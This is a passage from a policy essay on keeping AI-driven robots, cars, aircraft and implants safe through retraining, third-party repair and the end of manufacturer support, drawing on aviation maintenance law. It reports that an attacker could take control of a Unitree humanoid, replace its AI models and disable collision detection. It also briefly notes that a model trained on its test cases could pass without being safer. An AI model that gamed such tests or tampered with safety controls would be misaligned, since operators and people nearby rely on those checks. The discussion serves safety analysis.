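The largest loss came from the first stage of building a robot model. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained a general vision-language model on robot movements alone, and the model's score on a test of recognising objects in pictures fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher because the questions are yes-or-no, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the ability to recognise objects. It would probably also have lost any ability to refuse in words.

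None of these experiments measured how much safety behaviour remains after a robot model that reliably refuses, stops and avoids people is fine-tuned for an ordinary job. Until one does, users have little basis for assuming that the behaviour will survive without examples of it in the training data, so they have good reason to include them.

### Open controls and late patches

Some parts of a robot can be open to outside developers while others are closed. Chen and colleagues could run Physical Intelligence's π0 model on a Franka arm because the arm accepts movement commands from outside software and the model's weights are public. By contrast, the humanoid maker Figure did not release the weights of its Helix model when it introduced the model in 2025, and Google DeepMind at first limited its Gemini Robotics model to selected testers. The Chinese maker Unitree encrypts the firmware of its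 G1 EDU, a humanoid popular with research labs.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme described how an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a G1 despite its encryption. Unitree's servers would give a robot's secret key to anybody with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could replace the onboard AI models and disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds. An industrial safety controller is meant to keep working when the task software fails, but on the G1 the same intruder could apparently tamper with both the AI models and the collision detection.

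Unitree corrected its servers within about two months of Laflamme's report, which closed that route of attack for every robot without owners having to do anything. Faults inside the robot took longer to fix. The day after Laflamme published, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm which firmware version would fix them. Unitree released a firmware version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), but Laflamme has not tested it.

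The company had handled an earlier flaw worse. Researchers contacted it in May 2025 about a weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of four models, and it stopped replying that July, according to Red Hot Cyber. They published their findings in September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records that one flaw affected all four models because they share firmware. Shared firmware can also make one correction useful to many owners.

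Sometimes a robot's owner has to fix its software. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that after researchers found an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, the public vulnerability record included advice for owners to disable part of the software. Owners can do that only if the robot's design lets them change its software. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, has a flaw that lets anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it without a password, and Spain's cybersecurity agency has reported no fix.

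A new public database suggests that such gaps are common. Of its 255 records of robot flaws, only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix by mid-November 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Some of the others may have fixes that nobody recorded.

A government can also stop makers from patching their robots. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of security risks, which would have barred their makers from updating models already approved for sale. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifts that bar until at least 1 January 2029 for updates that protect consumers. These cases support giving owners a secure way to fix or isolate a robot when its maker does not.

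### Retraining a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse uses mobile robots to carry goods down narrow aisles. (ISO 10218 mainly covers robot arms, while ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks.) A learned model chooses each robot's path and speed. The robots drive at 1 metre per second and slow to 0.5 at gaps between the racks, where workers may step out. A separate safety controller limits each robot to 1.5 metres per second and stops it if a laser scanner detects somebody in the robot's path.

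To save time, the warehouse fine-tunes the model on recordings of a skilled operator driving fast through the aisles at night, when nobody else is there. The retrained robot drives at 1.5 metres per second throughout, including past the gaps.

If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs about 0.28 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5² ÷ 2) and about 1.58 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If a worker steps out one metre ahead, a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second under the old model stops in time. At 1.5 metres per second under the retrained model, it hits the worker at about 1.1 metres per second, even though the scanner has worked correctly and the robot has never exceeded its limit.

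| Protection | What provides it | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | Separate circuit | Survives |
| Limit of 1.5 metres per second | Safety controller | Survives, unless somebody raises it |
| Braking for a person in the scanner's view | Scanner and safety controller | Survives, but may act too late at the new speed |
| Slowing at gaps | Model | May disappear |
| Avoiding a load that overhangs above the scanner's beam | Model and cameras | May weaken |
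| Refusing to enter an aisle closed for cleaning | Model | May disappear |

A careful integrator would have set a lower speed limit for the gaps in the safety controller's settings, but might not have noticed the need if the original model always slowed there. The warehouse therefore has to find out which protections came from the model before retraining it, and have the integrator reassess the site afterwards. In the EU, the change might also give the warehouse a manufacturer's duties. The robot may also start braking for the racks, because a faster robot needs a longer scanning area. Shrinking that area to keep the robot moving would weaken a protection that the retraining had not changed.

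Even simple protection can help when it is separate from the robot's model. Pham and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested a guard that blocks a simulated robot's risky forward movements, steers it clear and then returns control to the model. The guard cut steps with a collision by 62–98% across five navigation models, without retraining them. The robots also reached their destinations more often, because they no longer got stuck against obstacles. The test only partly matches the warehouse, where a worker may step out too late for any guard to prevent a collision.

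The warehouse could instead have the safety controller enforce a limit of 0.5 metres per second at the gaps, if the robot can locate them reliably, for example from markers in the floor. In a 50-metre aisle with 10 metres of gaps, the original robot takes 60 seconds and the retrained one about 33. With the enforced limit, the retrained robot would take about 47 seconds, saving half as much time as the warehouse had hoped.

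## Aviation: licensed repair shops and separate approval of changes

Aviation regulators license people and businesses to do maintenance, and approve design changes separately. An airline can hire an independent shop to maintain its aircraft, but it cannot change the software that controls them unless a regulator has approved the new design. A warehouse, by contrast, can often retrain its robots without asking a regulator.

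### From certificate to signature

In the United States, a repair station is a maintenance business with a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It may belong to an airline, a manufacturer or neither. The conditions for the certificate are in eCFR's *Part 145—Repair Stations*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rules for the work itself are in eCFR's *Part 43—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*. A business goes through six steps:

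1. It applies with an operations manual, a quality control manual, a training programme and a list of what it wants to work on. The FAA inspects its premises, equipment and staff. An applicant that meets the requirements is entitled to a certificate, though the FAA can refuse people who helped cause an earlier revocation.
2. The FAA gives it ratings for airframes, engines, propellers, radios, instruments or accessories. A limited rating may cover a single model.
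3. For each job, it follows the maker's current manual or another method the FAA accepts. Its tools must be those the maker recommends or at least equivalent. The work must leave the aircraft or part at least equal to its original or properly altered condition.
4. Trained staff do the work under a supervisor, who in the United States must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. An inspector then examines the result.
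5. An authorised person signs the return to service, a statement that the aircraft or part is fit for use after the work. The record describes the work and gives the date and the signer's certificate number. The owner gets a copy, and the shop keeps its records for at least two years.
6. The shop must report serious defects to the FAA within 96 hours, and FAA inspectors may visit at any time.

A technician's signature covers only the work performed. If an aircraft contained a learned model, a technician who reloaded the model's weights would vouch for the loading, not for how the model behaves.

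Calibration gets more scrutiny in aviation than it usually does in a garage. Under Part 43, calibrating an aircraft instrument is a major repair, which a repair station may sign off only if it followed approved technical data. The one-page report in the British windscreen dispute would not have met that standard.

The repair shop ratings are older than the technology, and no class is specifically for software. One class covers instruments that depend on "electron tubes, transistors, or similar devices". The FAA proposed abolishing several of these categories in 2012, according to its *Repair Stations* rule document, but they remain in force.

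The European Union has a similar system, also called Part-145, in which an approved organisation issues a certificate of release to service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the technical rules, and national authorities supervise most of the shops.

### Access to the maker's manuals

A repair station normally has to follow the maker's manual, so a maker that also sells repairs could shut out competitors by withholding the manual. eCFR's *Instructions for continued airworthiness and manufacturer's maintenance manuals having airworthiness limitations sections* restricts this. For designs submitted for approval after 28 January 1981, the holder of the design approval must give the owner a complete set of maintenance instructions and make them available to anyone the aviation rules require to follow them. The FDA, by contrast, only encourages medical device makers to publish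 what repairers need.

The aviation rule does not set a price for maintenance instructions. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), the shops' trade body, has campaigned for a "fair and reasonable" one, and its *ICA Efforts* compares the dispute to restrictions on consumer repair. The parties also disagree about which documents the duty covers. An aircraft manual may refer the mechanic to a separate component manual written by a supplier. The FAA acknowledged that the availability of instructions was "a complex and controversial" issue in *Request for Legal Interpretation Concerning Availability of Component Maintenance Manuals*, its reply to a question from 2009.

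Some makers have gone further and reserved work for themselves. In 2013 Piedmont Propulsion Systems, a certificated propeller shop, complained to the FAA that certain propeller makers' instructions required some mandatory inspections and repairs to be done only at the makers' own facilities. Piedmont therefore could not get the instructions it needed to finish those jobs. The effect is similar to that of server authorisation, although the restriction is written in a manual.

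Enforcement has been uneven, according to the shops. FAA officials have repeatedly said that makers must share their instructions, but when one correspondent asked who would enforce the duty, the agency's lawyers referred him to its programme offices. AIN's *Mx Manual Issues Still Hamstring MROs* (2016) reported that shops were still struggling to get access, and ARSA (2021) urged the government to end what it called inconsistent enforcement. These complaints come from businesses that would gain from cheaper manuals, but they suggest that a right to repair information needs active enforcement, since this one had by then existed for four decades.

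A new shop must have the technical data when the FAA inspects it for a rating, but the manufacturer may argue that it owes the data only to shops that already have the rating. A shop without the manual can develop another repair method and get the FAA to accept it. Companies other than the original manufacturer can also get approval to make replacement parts. Both routes take engineering skill and money that a small shop may not have.

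### Restoring a design and changing it

Every mass-produced aircraft model has a type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design. A repair station may restore an aircraft to that design. It may also install a change that somebody else has had approved, but its certificate doesn't authorize it to approve a significant new design of its own.

eCFR's *Subpart D—Changes to Type Certificates* defines a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. An outsider who wants to make a major change short of an entirely new design must apply for a supplemental type certificate (STC), which adds the change to the existing approved design. Under eCFR's *Subpart E—Supplemental Type Certificates*, an applicant who shows that the altered aircraft meets the applicable safety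 requirements is entitled to the certificate, and the original maker cannot veto it.

The FDA's line between servicing and remanufacturing has a similar purpose, but there the repairer makes the first decision about which side a job falls on. In aviation, the person who may do a job and the authority for doing it both depend on the task:

| Job | Who may do it | Authority for the work |
|---|---|---|
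| Update a database from the cockpit, without tools | A pilot | The maker's instructions |
| Swap a plug-in navigation unit on a private aircraft | A pilot who owns or operates it | An approved unit with instructions |
| Reload approved flight-control software | A licensed mechanic, a rated repair station or the airline | The maker's manual |
| Install another company's autopilot | A licensed mechanic or a rated repair station | That company's STC and its written permission |
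| Significantly change how the autopilot behaves | Nobody, until the new design has approval | An STC or an amended type certificate |

The first row could become a loophole for learned models, because weights are also data that a pilot might be able to load without tools. But weights determine what the software does, while a navigation database supplies facts such as airport locations. Regulators would have to treat new weights as a design change to keep them subject to separate approval.

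### A software update on the Airbus A320

In late 2025 an A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost a little height. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, if that computer ran software version L104. In the worst case, the resulting movement could overstress the aircraft. EASA described the computer's malfunction as only a possible contributing factor in the original event.

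The change first went through design approval. On 28 November, Airbus engineers approved instructions to return to the previous version, L103+, under design authority granted by EASA. EASA made the instructions compulsory with an emergency directive that took effect the next day. Affected aircraft had to stay on the ground until they were fixed, except that each could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. The action covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

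The installation was then handled as maintenance. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) gives the steps for aircraft that can load software directly. A technician reads the part numbers of both computers to confirm which version they have, then opens a circuit breaker and loads L103+ into the first computer. The technician checks that the part number has changed, closes the breaker and repeats these steps for the second computer. On other aircraft, the technician replaces both computers with units that already contain the right version. Airbus estimated three hours of labour and asked operators to report back within a week.

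An independent shop with the right rating could do this without the source code, because it only had to install an approved version and confirm that it was there, not judge whether L103+ was safe. The same procedure would work for a learned model if each approved set of weights had its own part number.

The case also shows the limits of approval, because L104 was itself an approved version. Airbus's list of modifications describes it as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard". The system did well at finding the affected aircraft and putting back an older version within days. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) updated the order to permit other suitable versions, banned L104 from the corrected aircraft and required changes to their flight manuals.

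### Garmin's autopilot, an outsider's modification

Garmin, an electronics company, sells the GFC 500 autopilot for small aircraft that other companies built. To do so, it obtained a supplemental type certificate (STC). Owners then had licensed installers fit the system and sign off on the work.

The pitch trim on one Beechcraft Bonanza ran away when the pilot switched on the autopilot. Pitch trim adjusts the tail so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls, and a runaway can leave the pilot struggling against a strong force. Owners of affected aircraft had to disable the electric trim until Garmin had a correction. AIN's *Garmin Resolves GFC 500 Autopilot Runaway Pitch Trim Issue* (January 2023) reported that the FAA had approved the new software.

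That October the FAA proposed to require the update. AVweb's *AD Mandates Garmin Autopilot Software Fix* estimated that it would affect about 5,900 aircraft and cost $85 for each, or roughly $500,000 in all, with a year to comply. The final order, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Airplanes* (2024), also prohibits installing the earlier versions. An outsider's STC therefore brings continuing obligations as well as permission to sell. If the product proves unsafe, the regulator can identify the affected aircraft by the certificate number and order a correction.

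Another Garmin product, Autoland, has worked in a real emergency. It can choose an airport, fly there and land without help from a pilot. FLYING's *Garmin to Put Autoland, Autothrottle on Select King Airs* describes the retrofit version for King Air twin-engine turboprops, which Garmin offers under an STC. Blackhawk Aerospace installed it on a 1984 aircraft in February 2025. On 20 December that aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado, and Autoland took over and landed it. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that the two pilots were conscious and could have intervened but chose to leave the system on. Autoland also sent air traffic control an incorrect message that the pilot was incapacitated. One landing cannot establish a failure rate, but it shows that an outside company can lawfully add a very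 demanding safety function to a 41-year-old aircraft.

### The Tamarack winglets

Regulators' handling of Tamarack Aerospace is harder to judge. Its winglets, vertical wingtip extensions that save fuel, put extra load on the wing, so a control unit moves small surfaces to relieve it. Tamarack obtained an STC for the winglets on Cessna Citation jets in December 2016. In November 2018, a Citation with the winglets rolled and crashed in Indiana.

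EASA issued an emergency directive in April 2019, and the FAA grounded all 91 modified aircraft in May, citing the crash investigation and six reports of uncommanded rolls. AOPA, the private pilots' association, reported at the time that the FAA had rejected Tamarack's interim proposal, which involved disabling the system and taping over the moving surfaces. By July the two regulators had agreed on a way for the aircraft to fly again, according to NBAA (2019), the business aviation association. By then Tamarack had filed for bankruptcy protection, from which it emerged in 2021.

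That year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded that the winglet system had malfunctioned and caused the roll. Tamarack petitioned against the finding, and in February 2024 the board withdrew it for lack of sufficient evidence and left the cause undetermined (AOPA's *NTSB reverses findings that pinned fatal accident on Tamarack winglets*). A month later the FAA (2024) proposed another directive after a report that the system had failed without alerting the crew.

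The FAA could reasonably ground the jets after six reports from so small a fleet, even though the crash evidence later proved weaker than it looked. But a company with one main product is less able to survive two months without deliveries or flights than a large manufacturer. A regulator with similar power over third-party AI modifications would need to provide a quick appeal and a clear way to return modified systems to service.

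### What licensing has failed to prevent

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire began in a cargo hold that contained chemical oxygen generators, which become very hot when they go off. SabreTech, a certificated repair station in Miami, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft. Its workers had not fitted the safety caps that prevent accidental firing, although signed work cards indicated that they had. The shipping paper described the generators as empty.

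The NTSB blamed SabreTech for the way it prepared and labelled the generators, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of hold. It also said the FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's maintenance programme or SabreTech's certificate. SabreTech was certified and had procedures, but the signatures on its paperwork were false and nobody checked them against the canisters. US repair stations that handle hazardous materials must now train their staff in handling them.

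The trade in spare parts also depends on documents. Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran AOG Technics, a British parts dealer, from his home in Surrey. Between January 2019 and July 2023, it sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates, which certify that a part is airworthy. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. Zamora altered genuine certificates on his computer and invented employees to sign emails. The fraud ended after an airline asked the engine maker Safran to check one certificate and Safran recognised it as a fake.

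Regulators in Britain, the United States and the EU then issued alerts, and airlines grounded aircraft to look for the parts. Zamora pleaded guilty in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* puts the losses to airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million. Cryptographic signatures would have made the certificates much harder to forge but could not have shown that a part was sound.

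Official audits have found weaknesses in ordinary shops too. In 2003 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported problems at 18 of the 21 repair stations his staff visited, including improper parts, outdated manuals and badly calibrated tools. Auditors tend to choose sites where they expect to find problems, so this share may overstate how common the problems were. A follow-up in 2008 found that nine large airlines outsourced 71% of their heavy airframe checks in 2007, up from 34% in 2003, and that the FAA still lacked good information about where the most important work was done.

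### Independent shops and makers' shops

There seems to be no good published comparison of safety between independent and manufacturer-owned repair shops. The audits compare airlines' own maintenance with outside maintenance, and some of the outside shops belong to manufacturers. Fatal accidents on US airlines became rarer while outsourcing grew, so outsourcing evidently did not cause a large increase in crashes. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved in those years, which could have hidden a smaller one.

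Individual accidents don't show whether manufacturers or independent shops do safer work. An independent contractor contributed to the ValuJet crash, but the deadliest accident involving a single aircraft followed a repair by the manufacturer. Boeing incorrectly repaired the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines 747 in 1978, and the bulkhead failed seven years later, killing 520 people. Aviation law applies much the same standard to manufacturers and independent shops, which seems right when nobody has shown that either is safer.

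### Learned models in aircraft

Conventional aviation software has to be traceable, which means developers link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test. Nobody can link a requirement to a specific group of weights in a learned model, so regulators need other evidence that the model is safe.

EASA has gone furthest towards writing rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work jointly with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA said developers should provide evidence that a system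 works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions in which they intend it to operate. It said they should also control the quality of training data, monitor performance and track which version is in use.

The proposal builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, but not models that keep learning in flight. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Under either approach, developers can change a model after approval, but as a new version with new evidence.

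Suppose an outside company holds an STC for a camera system that recognises runways and warns pilots who are not lined up with one. The company retrains the system's model on snowy airports. If the new weights alter when the warning sounds, the change probably has an appreciable effect on the aircraft's operation and is therefore major. The company would test the new model on snowy runways, and also on all the conditions in its original domain because retraining risks negative flips. After approval, a repair station could load the new weights and check the part number, as technicians did on the A320. A repair station that retrained the model itself would first need its own design approval, however skilled its engineers were.

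Separate approval makes silent changes less likely, but the regulator must still work out which tests would reveal a lost safety behaviour. It also delays improvements. If the old model misses one snowy runway in 50 and the new one misses one in 500, then during each month of review pilots will go without some useful warnings that the new model would have given.

### How far the comparison holds

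Aviation combines independent maintenance with strict control of design. Its limited ratings, which license a shop to work only on particular makes or types of equipment, could also help car repairers, who cannot easily master every brand. A garage might qualify for three brands and refer other cars elsewhere.

Aircraft come in relatively few types, and thousands may share one approved design. An outside company can therefore bear the cost of testing a change if it can sell that change to many owners. An approval that cost $1 million would add about $170 to the price of each of 5,900 autopilots. A farmer who retrained a tractor's model for the dust on one farm would have to pay for the whole approval. The supplemental type certificate (STC) is least suited to local retraining, which is the change outsiders most want to make to many AI systems.

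Records are also weaker outside aviation. EASA could order airlines to fix every A320 with a particular part number because each aircraft has a registered operator and a maintenance history. Cars have registered owners, but a used car seldom comes with a full record of repairs and modifications. Many home robots have no register, so nobody could find every machine running faulty third-party weights unless the machines automatically reported which weights they were using.

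Airlines also have maintenance departments and lose their licence to operate if they neglect the work. A household has neither the expertise nor the same incentive, and three hours of a licensed technician's time could cost more than a cheap robot lawnmower is worth. A three-hour A320-style visit for each of the 218,868 Teslas with the rear-view camera fault would have taken about 657,000 hours of labour in total, which a wireless update avoided. Such updates give cars an advantage over aircraft, though they can spread a faulty version as quickly as a fix.

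Small private aircraft are a closer match than airliners, since their owners are often individuals who use small workshops. But their pilots are trained, and the aircraft normally need a yearly inspection. Part 43 exempts most experimental aircraft, a category that includes many home-built ones. Owners of experimental aircraft can change a great deal without an STC, but the FAA restricts where these aircraft fly and generally bars them from carrying paying passengers. An owner who installs an altered copy of openpilot has similar freedom to experiment, but drives on ordinary roads among other people.

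## When the manufacturer stops support

Keeping outsiders away from a machine's software protects people only while the manufacturer maintains it. If researchers find two serious security holes a year in a delivery robot and the manufacturer takes two months to patch each, the robot is exposed for about four months of every year. If the manufacturer stops support and nobody else may patch the robot, it has ten open holes after five years. Its surroundings also change, and its sensors still need calibration after repairs. Outside work can still go wrong, but the alternative then is no maintenance.

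### What fails first

Servers tend to be shut down early because someone has to pay for them every month. Functions that rely on them stop immediately, as does server authorisation, so a garage may become unable to pair a camera on the same day the owner loses the phone app. Security patches also end, though the owner may not notice. If the manufacturer's signing key is lost, the product continues to reject software from anyone else, regardless of its quality.

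Workshops that already have calibration tools can keep using them after support ends, unless the tools need to log in to the manufacturer's servers. Spare parts are available until the stock runs out. Parts that fit only one model, such as a windscreen, are the hardest to replace.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

The Argus II, from the Californian company Second Sight, gives some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sends video to a processing unit on the user's belt, which reduces it to 60 pixels. An implant then stimulates the retina in that pattern. More than 350 people received one.

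In July 2019 the company wrote to users that it was phasing out the product but would keep a full support team, according to an IEEE Spectrum investigation that StatNano (2022) republished. On 30 March 2020 it laid off most of its remaining staff without telling users, and within weeks its manufacturing equipment was up for auction.

One user, Ross Doerr, then needed an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour. Scanning centres had instructions to call Second Sight before scanning anyone with the implant, but nobody answered, and Doerr had a CT scan instead. The latest published advice on his implant was nearly ten years old, according to Upworthy Science's *They received retinal implants to restore their vision*. An up-to-date safety document might have been enough to determine whether he could safely have an MRI, without access to code.

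Outsiders could replace the external parts. In November 2020 Jeroen Perk, a Dutch customs investigator, dropped his processing unit and it shattered. He asked other users and doctors for help, and they had spare parts. By February 2021 he could see with the device again. Neither account of the repair mentions any test beyond Perk's own use of the rebuilt system.

Nobody could repair Second Sight's eye implant. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that the only option for a failed implant is to remove it. The company's collapse was only part of the reason. Barbara Campbell's system shut down in 2013, as she was about to walk down a flight of subway stairs, and Second Sight, then still in business, could not revive it.

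The company was not short of money for long. Upworthy Science reports that it had nearly $70 million in cash at the end of 2021, but it was concentrating on a new brain implant. It merged with a drug-implant company in 2022. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the vision business was about to change owners again and that its auditors doubted it could keep going.

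### The Fisker Ocean

When the carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, about 11,000 of its Ocean electric cars were on the road. Their owners formed the Fisker Owners Association the same month. That summer the bankruptcy cut off access to Fisker's diagnostic tool, FAST, as the association's *How we got here* records. Electrify News' *The Real Cost of Fisker’s Bankruptcy* mentions a Southern California repairer who was approved to service the cars but lacked the tool. Independent shops later received it, and InsideEVs reported that one reopened dealership soon heard from at least 70 owners. By July 2026, 19 shops in the United States could service the Ocean, according to Hong's *‘Right to repair’ is coming to cars* (2026).

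The owners also fixed software. In November 2024 the central screens of some cars began to restart endlessly, and the only remedy was to replace an expensive module. By January 2025 the association had a fix that didn't require a new module. It later worked with Chevalier, one of Fisker's suppliers, on new software that lets a phone act as the car's key.

Owners had less success with Fisker's servers. Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company* reports that American Lease, which bought the unsold cars in October 2024, paid an extra $2.5 million for the source code and cloud services. It agreed to extend those services to private owners, but nobody signed the agreement. American Lease then asked the association to cover 58% of the running costs and refused to provide itemised invoices. The deal fell through, and owners lost their remote services.

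Electrek also writes that the brakes and airbags needed to contact Fisker's servers periodically. According to the Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026*, the connection went down in April 2025 and thousands of owners still drive their cars daily. The brakes evidently work without the connection.

A recall for a braking fault is better documented. The Ocean could unexpectedly lose some of its regenerative braking, which slows the car through its motor, and Fisker planned to correct this with a wireless update. Electrek says the failed deal blocked a pending software recall. But NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623* (2026) lists the work as completed on 3,503 cars by the end of 2024, 7,549 three months later and all 7,745 by the end of 2025. The block may have been brief or affected a different group of cars. Fisker itself filed these figures, and they are not based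 on an independent test of the brakes.

The association says the recalls continued because it took part in the bankruptcy case. Fisker later offered to reimburse owners who had paid someone else for recall work, with a deadline of 30 June 2026. In Europe, owners had to pay for the update themselves.

In June 2026 the association's members installed a package that included new driver assistance software. The association's timeline does not list who wrote that software or who tested it on the road. These details matter more for driver assistance than for a phone key, because an error could cause a crash. InsideEVs reported that a reverse engineer has also shown an Ocean steering itself with comma.ai's system, though the early version could not accelerate or brake.

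Windscreens are still scarce, some cars no longer start, and insurers have written off Oceans after minor accidents because parts and skilled labour are hard to find. The association openly acknowledges these problems and advises against buying an Ocean as an only car.

### Embodied's Moxie robot

Moxie was a robot meant to help children develop social and emotional skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days (Axios, *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, 2024).

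Embodied kept its servers running for several more weeks and released OpenMoxie, which lets a family run a substitute server on a home computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update first, because the company's servers would close by 30 January 2025. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* notes that OpenMoxie restored activities such as reading, but only for robots that had received the update in time.

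The robots still depend on an outside company, because setting up OpenMoxie involves opening an account with OpenAI. If OpenAI changed the model, the robot might respond differently to a distressed child even though nothing on the family's computer had changed.

Moxie's safety depends largely on what it says to children. Before its launch, Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, did not want people "just haphazardly putting content on the robot", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. OpenMoxie leaves each family responsible for the content. Embodied gave no assurance that OpenMoxie was secure or met any regulation, and promised no patches. Parents could watch how the robot behaved, but nobody was responsible for testing it for them.

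### Minimum support periods

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to support them for at least five years, or for their expected period of use if that is shorter, according to Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*. Security updates during that time must be free. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that makers must state when support will end at the time of sale and, where technically feasible, notify users when it does. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the main duties begin in December 2027. The Act excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so of these three products it would cover only a robot like Moxie.

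A five-year support period is short for a machine that may run for 20. Makers may take competitors' support periods into account when they set their own, so an industry that settles on five years may have little reason to offer more. The updates deal with security, and a duty to fix security holes would probably not cover a safety fault such as a robot's model failing to recognise workers in a new style of protective clothing.

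A support period also does little good once the company has gone. In a recording played during the radio interview with Strickland and Harris, Doerr said, "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". Lawmakers could require makers to pay into a fund that creditors cannot touch. If a small team and its servers cost $1 million a year, five years of support would add about $455 to the price of each of 11,000 cars. For 350 implants, it would add about $14,300 each, less than a tenth of the Argus II's price of around $150,000.

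### Depositing code and keys

Electrek wants carmakers to place their software in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions. Without escrow, source code is an asset for sale in a bankruptcy. American Lease paid $2.5 million, or about $227 for each Ocean built, and had its own fleet to run. Ocean owners would have been in a stronger position if the carmaker had deposited its software years earlier, on terms that bound any later buyer.

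It would be better to release a deposit when support actually ends, for example when a maker has left safety requests unanswered for 30 days, than only when the maker goes bankrupt. A bankruptcy condition would probably not have helped Argus II users, since the maker, Second Sight, raised new money and merged.

Electrek also argues that a dead manufacturer's software should go to the public. Much of the source code could reasonably be published so that owners and security researchers can inspect it. Publishing the signing key would be dangerous, because anyone could use it to sign malicious software for every car that accepts that key. A custodian should keep the key and sign only software that has passed agreed tests. (An exemption from section 1201 does not supply the key.) The custodian would need funding and technical staff, and might be liable for what it signed.

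Makers do not own everything in their products. Magna and other suppliers wrote much of the Ocean's core software, and the car's owners have concentrated on the screen, the wireless connection and diagnostics. A deposit would therefore need the suppliers' agreement from the start. It should also include the documents that Doerr's doctors lacked.

An untested deposit may turn out to be useless, so the custodian should build the software from the deposited code and confirm that it matches what is in the product. This check works less well for a learned model, because retraining it from a different random start gives different weights and, as Yan and colleagues found, some different answers. The custodian should therefore keep the exact weights as well as the means to retrain the model.

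### What a learned model needs

To run a model, a maintainer needs its weights, its architecture, the code that prepares camera images for it, and the settings that turn its outputs into actions, such as the confidence level at which a car brakes. What else the deposit should contain depends on what the maintainer has to do.

| Deposit | What it allows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, running code and settings | Reinstalling the model or moving it to a replacement computer | A way to tell whether a change has removed safety behaviour |
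| The above, plus test sets and pass marks | Checking a new camera or a retrained model against the original | The maker's examples for retraining |
| The above, plus training data and code | Retraining with old examples mixed in | Tests for behaviours that nobody wrote down |

If a maker deposits only one thing besides the working model, it should be the test sets. A maintainer can collect new training images and use the old model's outputs on them to guide the new one, which helps limit negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong). It is much harder to reconstruct the list of rare situations the maker had learned to test. The custodian should keep some of the test cases secret, since a model trained on them could pass without becoming safer.

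Training data is also the hardest part to hand over. It may contain scans of patients or film of pedestrians who never agreed to its release, and it may be too large to store cheaply. A random sample would be smaller but could miss the rare cases that matter most. If ten of 100,000 images show wheelchair users, a random 1% sample has about a 90% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰). The maker should keep all the rare cases and sample the common ones. Where privacy law forbids release, the custodian could let approved developers train on the data without taking a copy.

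For a product like Moxie, which now uses a rented model for conversation, even a complete deposit may not contain the model's weights. Before closing, the maker would need to find a substitute model whose weights it is free to deposit, and test it.

### Shutting down safely

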